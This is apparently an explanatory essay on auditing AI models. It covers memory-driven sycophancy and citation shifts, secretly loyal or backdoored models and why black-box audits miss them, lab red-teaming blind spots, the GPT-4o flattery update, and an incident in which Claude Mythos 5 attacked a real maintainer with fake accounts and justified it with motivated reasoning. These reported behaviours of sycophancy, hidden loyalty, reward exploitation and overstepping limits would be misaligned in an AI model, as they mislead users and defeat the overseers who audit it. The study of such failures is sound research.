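The shift for Republicans is much smaller. A change of 0.125 amounts to swapping one left-leaning article for a right-leaning one in about one answer in five. The occupations were college professor and real estate broker, which in the US tend to be held by Democrats and Republicans respectively. Neither had a significant effect, so these results show little sign that the models guessed a user's politics from her work.

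The average rise in misinformation citations isn't typical of any of the six models. Each model gave 50 answers with the distrust memory and 50 without it. With the memory, the number of answers citing the misinformation article rose from 12 to 27 for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 3 to 10 for Claude Fable 5.1, though the second rise could have been chance. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the number fell from 13 to 10. The OpenAI models never cited such an article. A citation isn't necessarily an endorsement, since a model may cite an article to dispute it. Because the memory combined distrust of the media with a theory about the election, the experiment can't separate their effects.

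Still, the Opus 5.5 result shows how much a test with an empty memory can miss. In this experiment, such a test would give a citation rate of 24%, while the rate for a user with the distrust memory would be 54%. If one user in ten had that memory and the others had none, the average would be 27%. An auditor who reported only that average would barely notice the problem, so auditors need to break results down by what the assistant has stored.

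### Why the search results had to stay fixed

In a live product, memory can change the sources in an answer because the model may search for different articles or choose differently from the same ones. News sites also change from hour to hour, so two answers can differ for reasons unrelated to memory.

Let Y be 1 if the answer cites the preferred publisher among its first three sources and 0 otherwise. Let S_m be the articles a live search returns when the assistant has memory m, and S_0 the articles it returns without a memory. The full effect of the memory is

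E[ Y(m, S_m) ] − E[ Y(0, S_0) ],

where E is the average over many runs. Hagar replaced both sets of results with the same ten articles, S*, and measured

E[ Y(m, S*) ] − E[ Y(0, S*) ].

Every query returns S*, so the query no longer matters. Each answer with a memory had a matching answer without one, from the same model, for the same question and with the articles in the same order. Only the memory and the randomness in the model's output could make the two answers differ, and the repetitions help to average out the randomness. The memory about a houseplant had no detectable effect, so the memory's content mattered, not just the presence of an extra sentence.

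The drawback is that the experiment leaves out the first route. In a product, the full effect could be larger if the model also searches for the publisher by name, or smaller if a live search returns nothing from that publisher.

An open harness also leaves out the instructions and search tools that companies write for themselves, and their memory systems, which outsiders can't inspect. Hagar warns that the findings may not carry over to these companies' products. Retrieval is the biggest gap, because TRACE put the memory in front of the model in every trial, whereas a product with several hundred notes might never retrieve one about a favourite newspaper for a question about the Senate. The experiment therefore measures what these models do with a note once they have it. Finding out how often a commercial assistant gives them one would require testing that assistant.

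### Memory and flattery

A user might want the assistant to take a favourite publisher into account, but memory can also increase sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear even when it is inaccurate or against their interests. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 students at American colleges use a chatbot for two weeks. The students sent it an average of 90 queries each.

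The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum. In each case, the forum's readers had decided that the person asking was in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it neither said nor suggested this. Another model scored the answers and agreed with the majority of three people on 81.5% of a sample. The models answered without any context, with a student's whole conversation history, and with a short memory profile made from that history.

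| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with full conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

For the first three models, a summary of the conversations had a much larger effect than the conversations themselves, though it can't have contained more information. The summary came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the information about the students. If so, an auditor could read every note in a user's memory without finding the cause of the flattery, because it came from how the harness presented the notes.

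Some of the effect did not depend on information about the user, because unrelated conversations of the same length, with no personal details, raised sycophancy by 5 to 15 points in three of the models. How well a model understood a student's personality made no detectable difference to how often it sided with the student.

How well a model understood the student did matter for politics. Two of the models explained policies on topics such as immigration and taxes, and the students rated how closely each explanation matched their views. Having the conversation history made no significant difference by itself, but when a model had inferred a student's views very accurately, its explanations moved towards those views by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale.

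Newer models have replaced all five, and the most recent of the five, GPT 5.1, showed no significant effect. The study is good evidence that memory can make a model more sycophantic, but weak evidence of how often this happens now. It is also a reason to distrust sycophancy tests run with an empty memory, since Gemini 2.5 Pro looked like the least sycophantic of the five when it had no context. The user is no better placed to notice the problem, because she sees the answer that takes her side but not the one she would have got without the memory.

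### Does memory win users over?

If memory made people feel close to an assistant and stop questioning it, users would become worse overseers at the same time as outsiders lost the ability to check it. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, tested part of this at Google DeepMind. They randomly assigned people to one of three relationship advice chatbots. One kept nothing between sessions, one received summaries of earlier conversations, and one received a profile drawn from a survey. The 992 people in the final sample talked to their chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day for five days.

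In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot each day and rated it as more competent and useful, with ratings rising at about the same rate. Average closeness was 4.16 without personalisation, 4.18 with memory and 4.22 with the survey profile. Participants clearly noticed the personalisation when they had it, so the similar results don't mean that the chatbots failed to use the information they had. Akbulut and colleagues attribute the increases mainly to repeated exposure. This is plausible, but the study had no group without a chatbot, so it tests the effect of exposure much less directly than the effect of personalisation.

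The number of personal details people revealed rose faster in the memory group, though its members did not describe their conversations as more intimate. In a later task, the memory group accepted slightly more of the AI's plausible suggestions, but no more of its impossible ones. The researchers did not correct these exploratory results for the number of comparisons they made.

The groups also differed after the first session, when the memory group was less willing to follow the chatbot's advice than the group without personalisation. This had little to do with memory, since there was no earlier session to remember. The two chatbots differed only in their instructions, which in the memory group already included guidance on personalising. As in the sycophancy study, the wording of the harness seems to have had an effect of its own.

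These findings weaken one version of the worry, that memory itself makes users trusting. The study measured people's reactions and gave the chatbots no tasks, so it doesn't show whether an outsider can judge what a personalised assistant does. The findings also make a user's approval less useful as evidence. People came to see a chatbot as more competent over five days even when it had learned nothing about them, so the manager's growing confidence in her assistant doesn't show that it has come to understand her. The study was also much shorter than the year she has spent with her assistant.

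### Memory that never accumulated

Users may approve of memory processes that aren't running. *Where the Evidence Lives* (Ikeda and Ishikawa, 2026) reports two researchers' audit of Lita, an AI companion they had built and deployed to nine colleagues for about a month. Lita's memory had three layers: facts from conversations, observations about each user's habits, and a first-person account of how Lita itself was changing.

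In the second and third layers, a new observation that matched an old one was supposed to strengthen the old one. The software split entries at spaces and treated two as a match if they had at least three words in common. The entries were in Japanese, which doesn't put spaces between words, so each entry counted as one long word and no two could match.

| Memory layer | Entries written | Entries kept | Did the strengthening process run? |
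|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 253 | 253 | It worked as designed |
| Users' habits | 402 | 106 | Never |
| Lita's account of itself | 184 | 50 | Never |

Every entry in the two broken layers stayed at its starting confidence of 0.3. The software was supposed to delete the entry with the lowest confidence when a layer was full, but because all the entries were tied, it deleted the oldest. The records of people who talked to Lita more therefore lost more observations. The most talkative participant's record kept 12 of 61 observations, while the least talkative participant's kept 10 of 15.

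The participants didn't detect this. On average, they rated Lita's memory of past conversations two thirds of the way up the scale, which was fair because the layer for facts worked. They rated its understanding of their interests at the midpoint, although the layer behind it had discarded nearly three quarters of its observations. They were more sceptical of Lita's claim that talking to people had changed it, and only one of the nine agreed. Ikeda and Ishikawa argue that people notice when an assistant recalls something but can't notice the hundreds of observations it discards, so they may credit the broken layers for what the working one does. They acknowledge other explanations, such as how little time people spent with Lita.

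Even the researchers didn't find the fault until about four months after deployment. Users had a command that listed what Lita remembered about them, but the list didn't show what the software had deleted or whether it had ever strengthened any entry. Finding that out required the logs and source code, which only the operator had. One home-made companion can't show how common such faults are, but it does show why an auditor shouldn't accept an assistant's description of its own memory, or its users' satisfaction, as evidence that the memory works.

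### Four ways to audit an assistant with a memory

The easiest way for an auditor to supply some of the missing context is to invent a user profile and load it into two accounts that differ in only one detail. Earlier audits of search engines ran identical accounts at the same time to measure how much results vary by chance, and TRACE uses repeated runs for the same purpose. Because unrelated conversations can change a model's behaviour, the control account should have an equally long history without the detail. If the control account were empty, the auditor couldn't separate the effect of the detail from the effect of having any history.

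The cost depends on how small an effect the auditor wants to detect. If p₁ and p₂ are the rates in the two groups, the number of answers he needs in each is roughly

n ≈ 7.85 × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

which gives him an 80% chance of finding a real difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm. To detect a rise from 24% to 54%, as with Opus 5.5, he needs about 38 answers per group. To detect the average rise across the six models, from 9.3% to 15.7%, he needs about 424. That is easy in an open harness. In a commercial product, the assistant may save his first question as a note that affects its answer to the second, so he might need a new account for every answer, or nearly 850 in total. Invented histories are also tidier than real ones. The auditor tests the memories he thought of, and the harmful one may be a combination he didn't.

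Real histories fix that, but they are expensive to collect. Jain and colleagues screened more than 500 people and invited 80. Fifty signed the consent form, and 38 provided usable data. Each received $75 for about five hours' work, or $2,850 for those 38 people. Participants could delete any exchange before the researchers used it, but only six did, removing a total of 14 queries. However, people who know that researchers are collecting their messages can keep sensitive ones out of the chatbot. People who refuse to donate may also differ from those who agree, and could have the most unusual memories.

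Donated conversations show what an assistant did for someone, but an auditor has to replay them to find out what it would have done without the memory. Jain and colleagues used their own memory system for the replays because the companies' programming interfaces did not expose the commercial ones. They suggest that users could instead run test questions in their own accounts, which would test the real product but take control away from the auditor.

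A third approach is to ask users to export what the assistant has stored. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) located memory updates in ChatGPT users' data files and compared each one with the message before it to see whether the user had asked for it. This takes users little effort and requires nothing from the company beyond the export. But the export covers only contents, the first of the four stages. It doesn't show an auditor which notes the harness retrieves, how it words them or what instructions accompany them, and Lita's case shows that he may not learn what the harness has deleted either. He could load the exported notes into an open harness and run paired tests there, which would make the notes realistic but not the rest of the system.

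Only the company can offer the fourth option, a test mode in the product itself. A useful one would let an auditor load a memory of his choice, freeze it so that his questions didn't alter it, and ask the same question with the memory on and off. It would also show him the exact text the model received and which model answered. This would close the gaps that TRACE leaves, but would take the company some engineering work. The auditor would also have to take the company's word that the test mode behaves like the product. He should check by buying a few dozen ordinary accounts, giving them the same histories and comparing the answers.

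For most questions, it makes sense for auditors to combine methods. They can use a few donated or exported memories to see what real ones look like, invented profiles modelled on those memories to have enough cases, and a test mode to check whether the results hold in the product.

### Checking an assistant without reading the diary

Auditors can do much of this work without reading about users' private lives. They can give an assistant invented user profiles and check whether it flatters its users or steers them towards certain sellers.

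When an audit needs a user's real memory, the test can run inside that user's account. Software there could ask the assistant a standard question twice, once with the memory and once without, and send the auditor only a score, such as whether the two answers recommended the same product. Ortutay reports that Muse already keeps each agent and its user's data together on a dedicated virtual machine, which would be a natural place to run such a test. One user's score could still reveal something about her, so the auditor should receive totals for a few hundred people. Nobody would have to read a conversation, but users would have to agree to the test and someone would have to pay for the extra answers.

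The accountant's problem is harder because he has to check one particular manager's spending, but he doesn't need her whole history. He can choose ten restaurant bills at random and ask which notes the harness retrieved when it made each booking. For Thursday's dinner, he would see the note about Harper's and perhaps one saying that J is a client. He would see the note about her medical appointment only if the harness had used it to choose the restaurant. If she withholds a note, he knows that something is missing and can treat the bill as unexplained, as he would if she had lost the receipt.

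This works only if the harness logs what it retrieves. Jain and colleagues recommend that chatbots show users which remembered details informed each answer, and the accountant could use the same log. It protects J less well, because J never agreed to appear in anyone's notes. Replacing names with labels such as "client" would help, and the accountant would usually still have enough information. Some disputes will still depend on a note that the manager refuses to show, and then someone with legal authority has to decide.

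Comparing answers with the memory on and off also measures only the memory's effect, because anything the two answers have in common cancels out. All six of Hagar's models favoured left-leaning publishers even without any memory, with average balances between −0.10 and −0.36. If an assistant's maker had trained the model itself to favour a particular restaurant chain, the assistant could recommend that chain with the memory on or off, and the accountant's paired test would find no difference.

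## Models with a hidden loyalty to one principal

The accountant needs a different comparison to find a preference that a company has built into the model itself. He can leave the memory unchanged, offer the assistant two similar restaurants, one from the favoured chain and one from outside it, and see which it books. But he can only choose this pair if he already suspects the chain.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a specific actor's interests without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. Such a model appears to serve everyone. Open loyalty doesn't cause the same problem. An agent that negotiates for a buyer should favour the buyer, and a seller who knows this can allow for it, as he would with the buyer's lawyer. *Loyal Agents* (2026) treats this kind of loyalty as a skill to train, in which the agent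 completes its task while holding back information the other side could exploit. Secrecy also prevents the public criticism that, along with competition, may restrain a loyalty written into a company's published rules.

Some loyalties fall in between, because nobody has announced them but anyone can see them.

### Grok 4's visible searches

In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4, a new chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering a contested question. Willison reports in *Grok* (2025) that he tested this by asking the chatbot for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. On his first attempt, the screen showed Grok searching the social network X for Musk's posts about Israel, Palestine, Gaza and Hamas before it answered "Israel". When the data scientist Jeremy Howard asked about the same conflict,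 54 of Grok's 64 citations referred to Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025).

The behaviour was inconsistent. Willison saw another user's example in which Grok searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". When he asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, Grok ran five searches and wrote a long comparison of the arguments. The standing instructions that Grok repeated to him on request didn't mention Musk and called for sources representing all sides. Willison guessed that Grok looked up Musk's opinion when asked for its own because it could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner.

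On 15 July, xAI gave much the same explanation, saying that the model had reasoned that an AI has no opinions and then searched for what Musk or xAI had said, to align itself with the company. xAI added and published an instruction that answers "must stem from your independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

Anyone with a subscription could check this loyalty because the search appeared on the screen with Musk's name in it. The same display shows whether the searches have stopped, but not whether the answers have changed. If the model had learned Musk's views during training, its answers could favor them without a search, and the new instruction would then remove the evidence but leave the preference. To check for this, an outsider would have to compare Grok's answers on many topics with Musk's known positions and with answers from other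 companies' models.

Later episodes show that outsiders can measure a leaning more easily than they can explain it. After the release of Grok 4.1 in November 2025, the chatbot told users that Musk was in better shape than the basketball player LeBron James. Complex's *Grok Glazingly Argues Elon Musk Is More Fit Than LeBron James* reports that Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", or questions designed to provoke such answers. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) describes a study in which Grok recommended the Republican candidate in 92% of nearly 500 electoral contests. Without web access, it refused to choose in 27 of 30 cases, so its recommendations probably depended heavily on the sources it found. But the researchers also noticed that some requests contained extra instructions the user couldn't see. Favouring a party is different from being loyal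 to a person, and the 92% figure doesn't show how much of the leaning came from the model, its sources or those instructions.

### Anthropic's blind audit

Grok's searches were visible. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a harder case, in which the model would not disclose its objective. One group of researchers gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden objective, and four teams who didn't know the objective investigated the model.

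The model did whatever it believed reward models would score highly, which included exploiting 52 fictional flaws in their scoring. For example, it believed that reward models gave any recipe a higher score if it contained chocolate, so it added chocolate to sushi. Its behaviour was aimed at a grader instead of a person, but the auditors faced the same difficulty as they would with a secret loyalty, because they could see odd behaviour without knowing whom it was meant to please.

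Three teams could study a representative sample of the training data as well as the model. The fourth had no training data and had to rely on questioning the model. After an open-ended investigation, every team learned about one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list other behaviours with the same cause.

The three teams with access to the training data succeeded. Their decisive evidence was a very small part of the data that described the flaws. A team that found this material could read the list of flaws directly or prompt the model for all its information on the subject. One researcher on the best-performing team found the material in 90 minutes.

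That researcher used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. The team gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the features it activated. Anthropic later found that searching the training data for text similar in meaning to that sentence worked equally well, so the team's success depended more on the data than on the tool. The tool was more useful when the investigation started from a symptom. Searching the data for a chocolate omelette found only recipes, but the features active while the model wrote such a recipe included some about reward models' flaws. Switching those features on and off showed that they caused the model to add the chocolate.

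The fourth team failed. Questions could turn up plenty of strange answers, but finding more of them would not have revealed the cause, because the 52 behaviours had only the model's belief about reward models in common. If an auditor asked why there was chocolate in the sushi, the model vaguely replied that it added depth of flavour.

Questioning might still have worked, because when auditors wrote the opening words of the model's private notes, the model sometimes continued them with a reminder not to mention reward models. One team's failure is also weak evidence, since that team may have been less skilled or less lucky than the others. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from the comparison and points out that real training data may not contain a small part that explains everything.

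### Five levels of knowledge

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested how much an auditor's prior knowledge matters when the loyalty is to a person. They studied versions of the open model Qwen-2.5 with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. These versions encouraged users to take extreme and harmful action on behalf of one unnamed politician, but only when the user already had extreme tendencies and wanted to act in that politician's favour. Otherwise, they behaved like ordinary assistants. In test conversations that met both conditions, the loyalty appeared about 70% of the time at all three sizes. When the conversation concerned a different politician, it appeared in at most 1% of conversations.

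The auditors ran black-box audits, in which they could only send inputs and read outputs. Their five techniques included asking the model directly, writing the start of its answer, and letting it play both sides of a conversation. They collected 150 responses from each model at each level of knowledge. The table shows how many revealed the loyalty.

| What the auditor knew | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
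|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1: models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Level 2: models can also have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Level 3: level 2, plus the conditions that activate the loyalty | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Level 4: level 2, plus the politician's name | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| Level 5: the name and the conditions | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

The original Qwen models, which had no hidden loyalty, also scored 0% at every level. At the first three levels, a model with a hidden loyalty is therefore just as likely to get a clean result as a model without one, so a clean result there isn't evidence either way.

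The percentages at level 4 are rates per response, so even a low rate can expose the loyalty when an audit collects many responses. If 4.7% of responses reveal the loyalty and each is independent, 62 responses have a 95% chance of including at least one that does. Each of the three models revealed its loyalty in between five and nine of 150 responses. Of three further versions of the 7-billion-parameter model, two revealed it only once and the third never did, so an audit can miss the loyalty even at level 4.

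An auditor might also fail to recognise when a model reveals its loyalty. Lamerton and Roger had another model flag suspicious responses, then checked each one by hand against the loyalty they knew about. Only 71 of 106 flags were correct. An auditor at level 4 doesn't know the conditions, so he would find it harder to tell a real admission from one the model had made up to fit his question.

The researchers also used Petri, an automated auditor that holds its own conversations with a model. Petri did not trigger the loyalty at the first three levels. At level 5, the loyalty appeared in 40%, 50% and 40% of its conversations with the three models, in order of size. But the smallest original model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of such conversations, although it had no hidden loyalty. Without the original model for comparison, an auditor could easily have flagged the wrong model as loyal.

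### Why more questions don't help much

An auditor who doesn't know whom a model serves has to find the right conditions by chance. Let q be the share of his questions that happen to meet them, and r the chance that the loyalty then shows. The number of questions he needs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q × r).

If r is 0.7, as in the test conversations, and one question in a million meets the conditions, he needs about 4.3 million questions. With 10,000 questions his chance of success is 0.7%, and with 100,000 it is about 7%. If he knew the politician and the conditions well enough to recreate them every time, three conversations would be enough.

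Lamerton and Roger suggest that an auditor could instead test every plausible principal under every plausible condition, though they consider a brute-force search too expensive. At 20 conversations per combination, 25 principals and 100 conditions would take 50,000 conversations. Knowing the principal would cut this to 2,000, and knowing the conditions would cut it to 500. Knowing the conditions therefore helps more in this example, although in the experiment it didn't help without the principal's name. The auditors at level 3 had no list of names to test, and a list would have made their knowledge of the conditions much more useful.

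The list of possible principals may be fairly short. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* estimates about 25 high-priority principals, mostly senior government officials and leaders of AI companies. Including every insider with access to training would add another 500 to 2,000 of lower priority. With 2,000 names, the search in the example would grow to 4 million conversations. The conditions are harder to list, since they could involve anything a user might reveal.

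Every test also needs a comparison. When Lamerton and Roger separately checked the 7-billion-parameter model at level 5, 18% of responses revealed loyalty to the politician it served, but 4 to 8% appeared to reveal loyalty to other politicians when their names were substituted. An auditor who tested only one of those other names might have reported a loyalty to someone the model didn't serve.

*Corporate Loyalty* (2026) applied this kind of comparison to an easily guessed principal, the model's own maker. The researchers used 25 types of question to ask models about controversies involving their own makers and other companies, and had judge models score the language, content and completeness of the answers. Some systems played down controversies more when their own makers were involved. Outsiders could detect this with questions alone because they knew whom to suspect and how to raise the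 subject. Showing a bias towards the maker is a much weaker finding than showing a planted loyalty.

More varied questions can also help. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, had an AI investigator examine 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, some of them secret loyalties. Using ordinary chat, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. It succeeded in 58.0% with the best version of an approach in which another model supplied a wide range of prompts. Tools for examining the models' internal activity did less well than this approach. However, the investigator could submit ten guesses each time, and some of the behaviours, such as flattery, appear in ordinary conversation. The improvement was also small for the hardest models to audit, so the study gives little reason to think that varied questions would expose a narrow loyalty.

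### What training data can reveal

An auditor can learn missing information from training data. A conversation that teaches a model to favour a politician shows who the politician is and when the model should act, so an auditor who finds and reads one can go from level 1 to level 5.

Lamerton and Roger asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate how concerning random samples of 100 training conversations were, on a scale of 1 to 5. They didn't tell it about the politician or the loyalty.

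| Share of the training data that was planted | Conversations rated 5 | Planted conversations among them |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

Even in the last case, an auditor would have to read only three conversations to find a planted one. This is much better than reading 450 responses from the three main models at each of the first three levels and finding nothing. But the samples are tiny and would contain only about 12, 6 and 3 planted conversations on average, so the monitor probably gave its top rating to fewer than half of the planted conversations.

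False alarms are the greater problem when planted conversations are rare. In each sample, the monitor also gave its top rating to two of the ordinary conversations, or about 2%. If a developer had a million training conversations, ten of them planted, a monitor with similar rates would flag about 20,000 ordinary conversations and four planted ones. Searching the flagged conversations for the names of likely principals would narrow them down, so knowledge of the principal helps here too. Lamerton and Roger also expect that more sophisticated attacks could evade data inspection, and *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* concludes that inspecting the content of training data is not enough by itself.

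### How far the results apply

The three Qwen models are small by current standards, and their loyalty was narrow. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* treats it as an open question whether anyone can build a broader version, in which the model looks for opportunities to help its principal in every conversation. Such a model would have more occasions to give itself away, but it could also judge when to act. Detection rates may be higher or lower in larger models. At level 5 they rose with size, but three models are too few to establish a trend, and a more capable model might recognise an audit and behave well until it was over.

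The weak loyalty also makes the audits hard to interpret. Petri often failed to trigger it even when given full knowledge of it, so some of the low detection rates may be due to an unreliable loyalty and not just poor auditing. Lamerton and Roger didn't examine the models' internal activity, but they think methods that do may be more effective.

In both experiments, somebody had planted the secret. The teams in Anthropic's audit knew that something was wrong with their model, so they had a reason to keep looking. An auditor of a commercial model has to decide when to stop looking without knowing whether there is anything to find.

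None of this is evidence that any deployed model has a planted secret loyalty. Grok 4 is the closest case, but *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines a secret loyalty as one that somebody caused intentionally, and xAI says nobody intended Grok 4's behavior.

### Traces in the developer's records

*How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* offers a more hopeful view. Whoever plants a loyalty has to interfere with training, which leaves traces in logs, data, the model's weights or the history of code changes. The essay cites Anthropic's audit as proof that investigators can find such traces. The prospect of an investigation may also deter people from planting a loyalty, since they have careers and freedom to lose, but it can't prevent a loyalty from emerging by accident.

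Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, recommend that developers keep tamper-proof logs and records of what data they used and where it came from. They warn that poisoned data may leave no obvious traces in the finished model. If so, the records matter even more, because an auditor can't count on recovering that information from the model.

*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* suggests another kind of record to check, employees' conversations with AI systems. According to the paper, attackers will probably rely on AI systems to do the technical work and will have to tell those systems what they want in fairly plain language. A developer could search these conversations for such requests, which should be easier than monitoring everything the AI systems do.

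These arguments are convincing when the culprit is a junior employee, but less so when the culprit controls the records. The same essay identifies company leaders and state actors as the greatest concern, partly because senior executives can reach the training systems and bypass monitoring. Such an executive may also be able to decide which logs an auditor receives, so better logging helps only if the auditor has a right to the logs. Records of tampering also wouldn't reveal a loyalty like Grok's, if xAI is right that it arose from the model's own reasoning.

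An auditor without access to the records can compare models from different companies, since one principal is unlikely to have influenced all of them. The accountant could send the same restaurant request to three companies' assistants and see whether only one keeps choosing a particular chain. This wouldn't prove a loyalty, because that assistant might have a different list of restaurants. But it would give him a possible principal to test for, and a specific reason to ask the assistant's developer for its training data and its contracts with the chain.

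## A lab that tests its own models

The assistant's developer already has the training data and contracts that the accountant would have to ask for. Its staff can also read the logs, retrain copies of the model and question the people who built it. No outsider starts with comparable access. AI companies, often called labs, use this access for red teaming, in which they assign people to find a system's failures before others do. But a lab's testers often expect the same failures as the colleagues who trained the model, so both groups can miss a failure that neither expects.

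### How testers come to share blind spots

If everyone at a lab worries mainly about malicious users, the trainers will teach the model to refuse malicious requests and the testers will write such requests to check that it does. Neither group will look for harm that can happen without a malicious user.

Hiring more testers helps a lab less when they miss the same faults as its existing testers. Suppose a lab's red team catches 80% of a model's faults. If a second team also catches 80%, independently of the first, the two together catch 96%. But if both teams work at the lab, and 15% of the faults are of a kind that nobody there has thought of, the two together catch only about 85%, even though each still catches 80%.

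Testers also reuse scenarios, because good ones take work to write and because running the same ones on every model makes the results comparable. The developers see the results and adjust the training. If a model fails 20 of 200 scenarios and its developers train it until it passes them all, its failure rate on the test falls from 10% to zero. Its failure rate in other situations may have fallen too, or it may still be 10%, and testers can no longer use these 200 scenarios to find out which.

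This drift is hard to resist because developers want a score that training can improve. Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, welcomed automated auditing because it gave the company "an alignment metric to hill-climb on", according to AEI's *AI has been a race to the bottom towards alignment*. Hill-climbing means making small changes and keeping the ones that raise the score. Leike added that the metric wasn't perfect, and Anthropic knows the danger. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for the Claude Mythos Preview model has a section on "Goodharting", the tendency of a measure to become uninformative once people optimise for it. A lab can limit the problem by hiding some scenarios from everyone involved in training, though each release decision based on the hidden set still reveals a little about it.

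In-house findings can also be hard for outsiders to use. A note that a model did "slightly worse than last time on the usual set" is clear to a colleague who knows the set and remembers the last result. An outsider who obtains the note a year later can't tell what was tested or how well the model did. Sometimes a tester can't explain a finding even to colleagues, which is part of what went wrong at OpenAI in April 2025.

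### The GPT-4o update

That month, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI withdrew it within days, and its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of how the update passed review.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Others were meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

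| Check before launch | Who or what judged the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of skills and behaviour | Standard sets of questions | Generally good |
| Trial with real users (an A/B test) | A small number of ChatGPT users | They seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing | OpenAI's own experts | Some felt it was slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | Nobody | The launch process had no such test |

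The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and were researching related problems, but that work was not yet part of the launch process.

OpenAI informally calls the hands-on tests "vibe checks". The testers are experienced model designers who have absorbed the Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave. Some of them disliked the new model's tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. The company had to weigh this vague unease against good numbers, and it launched the update because the users in the trial liked it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision and said the testers had sensed a problem that its other measures missed.

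OpenAI mistakenly treated users' approval as evidence that the model was good for them. People tend to like agreeable answers, so a larger trial would have given the same misleading result and made OpenAI more confident in it.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. Within a weekend, users were complaining that the model had become excessively flattering. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test in which someone posing as a person with an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations, and it wrote some that celebrated hunger. Willison (2025) had already heard from several journalists who wanted to cover the story. None of these people had special access, but they tried the model on problems that OpenAI's tests had left out, and they could recognise flattery.

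By Sunday, OpenAI agreed that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, a process that took about 24 hours. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. OpenAI disclosed the testers' doubts three days later, in the longer account. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the numbers looked good, and to give hands-on testing more weight. It also planned an optional early trial for some users and said it would announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

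### What an outside tester found in Claude Mythos 5

The public could easily spot flattery, but it takes a specialist to find out how a model behaves during a long hacking exercise. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, it reported that the model's behaviour in tests was "roughly comparable to Opus 4.8", another of its models. In July 2026, a test of Mythos 5 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) went wrong. The institute investigated and, in October, reported a large difference between the two models.

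The July test measured how well models could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the usual safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

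Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as "personas", so it might have honestly mistaken them for part of the exercise. In August, UK AISI said the evidence on this was mixed. Its October account, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), accompanied a series of experiments designed to test whether the mistake was real.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the worst run just before the model submitted the code, with a simulator in place of the internet. A model on a long task works partly from a summary of what it has done so far, and they edited this summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. When asked directly after about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually said that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when it resumed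 the task, it attacked in every sample, even after 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 samples.

The model's reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were often poor. For example, Mythos 5 took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though plenty of human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that let the model carry on. They suspect motivated reasoning, in which the model reaches the conclusion that suits its task instead of weighing the evidence. Such reasoning can mislead an auditor who relies on reading it, because each harmful step comes with an innocent explanation.

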